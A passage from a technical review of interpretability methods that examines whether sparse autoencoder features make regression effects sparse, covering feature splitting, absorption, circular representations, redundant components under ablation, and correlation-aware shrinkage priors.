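A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles also produce such neurons if their directions do not line up with the neuron axes. In that case, a rotation would be enough to restore sparsity.

### Whether SAE features restore sparsity

An SAE is a possible solution because it is meant to separate the features that superposition mixes together. If each SAE feature matched one feature of the model, regressing an outcome with few causes on the SAE features would give few nonzero coefficients.

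Some evidence supports this. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE recovered the true features exactly when it allowed the right number to be active at once. In real models, Liu and Deng tested whether each feature is tied to a coherent group of tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. These are the features whose ablation strongly changed the predicted token's score. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples.

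Controls with random features help show which evidence is convincing. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, including one that predicts a concept from a single feature. Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a few features can control a model's behaviour on a task, which is closer to measuring sparsity of effects. An SAE with untrained decoder directions did much worse on this test, so training does appear to concentrate some effects in fewer features.

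The evidence against comes mainly from differences between SAE features and the model's own. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Makelov and colleagues showed that the training objective alone can cause splitting. They drew data from two overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. Yet a random dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. In GPT-2 Small, they found a single yes-or-no property spread across at least ten SAE features.

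Splitting a feature replaces one effect with several, each harder to detect. In the earlier example with 10,000 texts and 32,768 candidates, the detection threshold is about 0.15 for a feature active on 10% of the texts. If the feature splits into ten, each active on 1%, the threshold for each rises to 0.46. An effect of 0.3 would be well above the threshold before the split but below it afterwards.

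### Absorption and the wrong sparsity level

Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, can occur when one feature implies another. For example, a feature for the word "short" implies the feature for words that start with S. In an ideal SAE, both features are active on "short", but an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by turning off the S feature there and including its direction in the "short" feature.

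Chanin and colleagues (2025) showed that absorption need not affect the reconstruction, in a derivation that Shi and colleagues reproduce. Suppose 9% of tokens start with S but are not "short", 1% are "short", and every active feature has the value 1. Dictionaries with and without absorption both reconstruct the activations exactly, but absorption reduces the average penalty from 0.11 to 0.10.

Absorption splits one effect into several in the regression. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values of the S feature and the "short" feature after absorption. A token starts with S if either is active, so the true S feature equals z₁ + z₂. If the true S feature has an effect of b on an outcome, both SAE features have an effect of b. If 50 common words absorb the S feature in this way, the regression has 51 effects instead of one.

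The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE feature for words starting with S was fairly accurate, with an F₁ score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Ablating the feature for "short" there lowered the correct letter's score relative to the incorrect letters by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by at most 0.5. The effect on this token was therefore extremely sparse, but a researcher who ablated only the S feature would have concluded that it had no influence there.

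Researchers usually measure absorption on first-letter tasks. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they train a probe for the letter, find the SAE features that best predict it, and count the cases where those features miss the letter. Chanin and colleagues reported average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates for wider and sparser SAEs. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and may not apply to other concepts. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to training that measures sparsity separately for each input. It adds a penalty for inconsistent feature selection across inputs and reports that this reduces both problems without worsening reconstruction.

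The allowed number of active features, called L0, also matters. In a toy model where 11 features were active on average, *Sparse but Wrong* compared SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. With an L0 of 5, every SAE feature mixed in parts of correlated features, because a mixed feature can represent two real ones at once. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures but kept many correct features. Shi and colleagues report that the paper considers the L0 of many commonly used SAEs too low. A sparser SAE can therefore spread the effect of one real feature over every SAE feature that contains part of it, which makes the effects less sparse.

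### Features with several dimensions and missing activity

Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that several language models represent days of the week as points on a circle. If an outcome depends on only one of the circle's two coordinates, a regression on both coordinates has a single nonzero effect. But an SAE may learn one feature for each day. The effects of these seven features are then the cosines of the days' angles. They range from 1.0 to −0.9, and none is zero.

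In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing the activity on the circle reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, which suggests that the circle contains the relevant information. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of SAE on curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they needed far more features to describe each curve than the number of dimensions it occupies. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for decades and others for the final digit.

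Features that are active on most inputs cause a different problem. The sparsity penalty applies every time such a feature is active, so an SAE may leave it out. This may be one reason reconstruction stays incomplete. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve in which the unexplained share of the variance falls as the SAE gets wider but levels off at about 19%. That limit is an extrapolation, so a different method might recover more.

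Unexplained variance is a poor guide to unexplained behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues split the activity representing a concept into a part closely tied to the words the model would produce and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. Conversely, Braun and colleagues (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) used 593 features to represent a direction whose removal had almost no effect after the first token.

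Researchers who run a regression on SAE features should therefore include the SAE's reconstruction error as a further factor, or at least test the effect of removing it. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing the errors in the residual stream, the main channel between a model's layers, severely disrupted the model. If an effect runs through this error, a regression with a sparse prior on the features alone can't find it, and may attribute it to a feature correlated with the error.

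On balance, SAE features seem to make effects sparser on a particular input or token, but less reliably for a broad concept across many inputs. The sentiment probe on GPT-2 described earlier is consistent with this, since its lasso kept about 1,400 features. A direct test would fit ridge and horseshoe regressions to the same outcome, first on the neurons and then on the SAE features. If the SAE restores sparsity, the horseshoe's advantage over ridge should be larger on the SAE features than on the neurons.

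### Why single ablations understate redundant components

Interventions avoid the problem of correlated measurements, but a model can have several components that do the same job. Suppose m components are interchangeable, like the two sentences in the earlier example that each contained the answer, so the log-odds of the correct answer rise by L if at least one of them is present. Ablating any one of them alone then has no effect, but ablating all of them lowers the log-odds by L.

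Random ablations do better, but only if m is small. When each component is kept with probability 1/2, adding one makes a difference only if all the others are absent, so its average effect is L/2^(m−1). The Shapley value is L/m, because the first component added in a random order produces the whole effect L, and each of the m components is equally likely to be first.

| Interchangeable components | Ablate one | Random ablations of half | Shapley value | Ablate all |
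|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5L | 0.5L | L |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06L | 0.2L | L |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002L | 0.1L | L |

Keeping fewer components makes redundant components easier to detect. If each of the ten stays with probability 0.1, the average effect of one is 0.39L. But the model then runs with most of its components missing, so its behaviour may bear little relation to its normal behaviour.

A component can also compensate for damage to another without being its duplicate. Suppose component A normally adds 1.0 to the log-odds, and a later component B adds 0.7 more than usual when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the log-odds by only 0.3, but ablating A while holding B at its normal output lowers them by the full 1.0. The first measurement gives the effect of removing A, and the second gives A's contribution when the model is intact.

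A sparse prior makes the underestimate worse. In the earlier example of 256 ablations of a context, the detection threshold was 0.38. At that threshold, a horseshoe prior would keep a contribution of 1.0 but would usually remove an apparent effect of 0.3.

An ablation can also show no effect because the chosen feature was inactive. In a toy experiment by Bal (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, a well-trained SAE had features whose directions closely matched 22 true features, but two of those SAE features never switched on when the true feature was present. In a degraded SAE, this happened for as many as 17. A researcher should therefore check that a feature is active before treating a null result as evidence of redundancy or irrelevance.

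### Reporting and shrinking groups

When the data cannot separate two factors, the researcher can report them as a set. If each posterior sample places the effect on only one of them, she can list the smallest set that contains the influential factor with 95% probability. In the example, this set contains both factors, and the sum of their effects is 0.5 with an interval of about ±0.1. She can also group factors in advance by their correlations.

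Methods that return a single list of factors can hide this uncertainty. *Variable Selection Using Shrinkage Priors* (2015) sorts the effects in each posterior sample into signals and noise, estimates the number of signals, and then uses the posterior medians to pick that many factors. The paper reports better results with the horseshoe than with the spike-and-slab prior when factors were highly correlated. In the two-factor example, the method would correctly find one signal and pick the first factor, but the list would not show the 27% chance that the second was responsible.

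A grouped prior gives correlated factors a shared scale. If the two factors share a prior standard deviation of 0.35, their estimates become 0.33 and 0.17, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.20. The separate peaks disappear, and the evidence that the group has an effect stays strong. However, the prior causes the effect to be shared between the factors, so the estimate of 0.17 is not evidence that the second factor has an effect.

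Some priors use the correlations between factors directly. Aguilar and Bürkner (2025), in *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression*, replace the independent effects of a global-local prior with

β ~ Normal(0, σ²τ² D_λ Ω D_λ)

where D_λ is the diagonal matrix of local scales and Ω is a matrix of prior correlations between the effects. They compute Ω from the inverse of the factors' covariance matrix. For two factors with a correlation of 0.99, this gives their effects a prior correlation of −0.99, which matches the shape of the likelihood. If the two local scales are equal, the prior then shrinks the sum and the difference by the same proportion, so it doesn't resolve which factor matters. A positive correlation in Ω would pull the two effects towards each other.

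In their simulations, this change improved effect estimates when groups of factors were strongly correlated, but it improved prediction only modestly. Aguilar and Bürkner advise against using it by default. *BALANCE* (2023), a method for tracing faults to their causes, combines the horseshoe with a similar correlation structure. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional linear models using an empirical correlation-adaptive prior*, use the data to choose whether to shrink correlated effects together or keep them apart. This is safer than fixing the choice in advance, but the data provide little evidence for either option if the factors almost never differ.

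### Priors on directions and explained variance

Piironen and Vehtari suggest applying the horseshoe to principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original factors. For the pair above, these are the sum and the difference. When both are rescaled to variance 1, their effects are 0.50 and 0.035, each with a standard error of 0.05. The horseshoe keeps the sum and removes the difference, which gives each original factor an effect of about 0.25. The posterior now has one main peak, and removing the difference adds only about 0.001 to the squared prediction error.

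Piironen and Vehtari did not test this idea, and the equal division is again an assumption. It also shrinks effects along directions with little variance, because the data contain little information about those effects. This could be a problem for a model's activations, where Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of the variance can account for most of the influence on behaviour.

For SAE features, the researcher can look for groups of features that together represent one subspace. Bhalla and colleagues identified groups for colours, days and temperatures from statistics on which features were active together, but could not identify them from the similarity of the features' directions. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that when SAE features did not reappear in a second training run, the subspaces containing them still did. A finding about a subspace may therefore be easier to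 reproduce than one about a single feature.

A prior on explained variance, such as the one in *R2 Priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression*, avoids some of the ambiguity. In the two-factor example, the pair explains a variance of 0.250 if the first factor has the whole effect and 0.249 if the two share it equally. For a whole layer, the explained variance is the same in every basis. The researcher can therefore estimate how much a group or layer matters without deciding which of its parts are the true units.

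### Varying the factors independently

These priors change how the posterior divides the effect between correlated factors, but only new data can show which factor is responsible. If the factors in the example varied independently, the standard error of each estimated effect would be 0.05 instead of 0.354. With a correlation of 0.99, the researcher would need about 20,000 runs to reach that precision.

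She can often do much better by choosing runs in which the factors differ. If k runs contain exactly one of the two factors, the standard error of the difference between their effects is 1/√k, and a typical result favours the correct factor by odds of e^(k/2). The odds are 2.7 to 1 with the original two such runs, and adding four more, two with each factor alone, raises them to about 20 to 1. She would need about 800 more runs to get the same improvement if she kept sampling as before. With 100 extra runs containing exactly one factor, the standard error of each effect falls to about 0.055.

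This is usually possible for prompts and test environments, but some combinations may be unnatural. If two instructions almost always occur together in practice, a prompt with only one of them might confuse the model or make it respond as if it were being tested. The estimated effects then describe an artificial mixture of prompts, which may differ from what users write.

Independent variation is harder inside a model. A researcher can switch SAE features on and off at random, but their directions may overlap. If the cosine between two feature directions is 0.3, removing one feature also changes the activations along the other direction by 30% of the amount removed. Each intervention therefore affects both directions, even though the on/off settings are uncorrelated. The researcher can also ablate the whole group of features at once and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of the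 single ablations. If the group's effect is much larger than that sum, its members probably substitute for one another, and a ranking of single features would be misleading.
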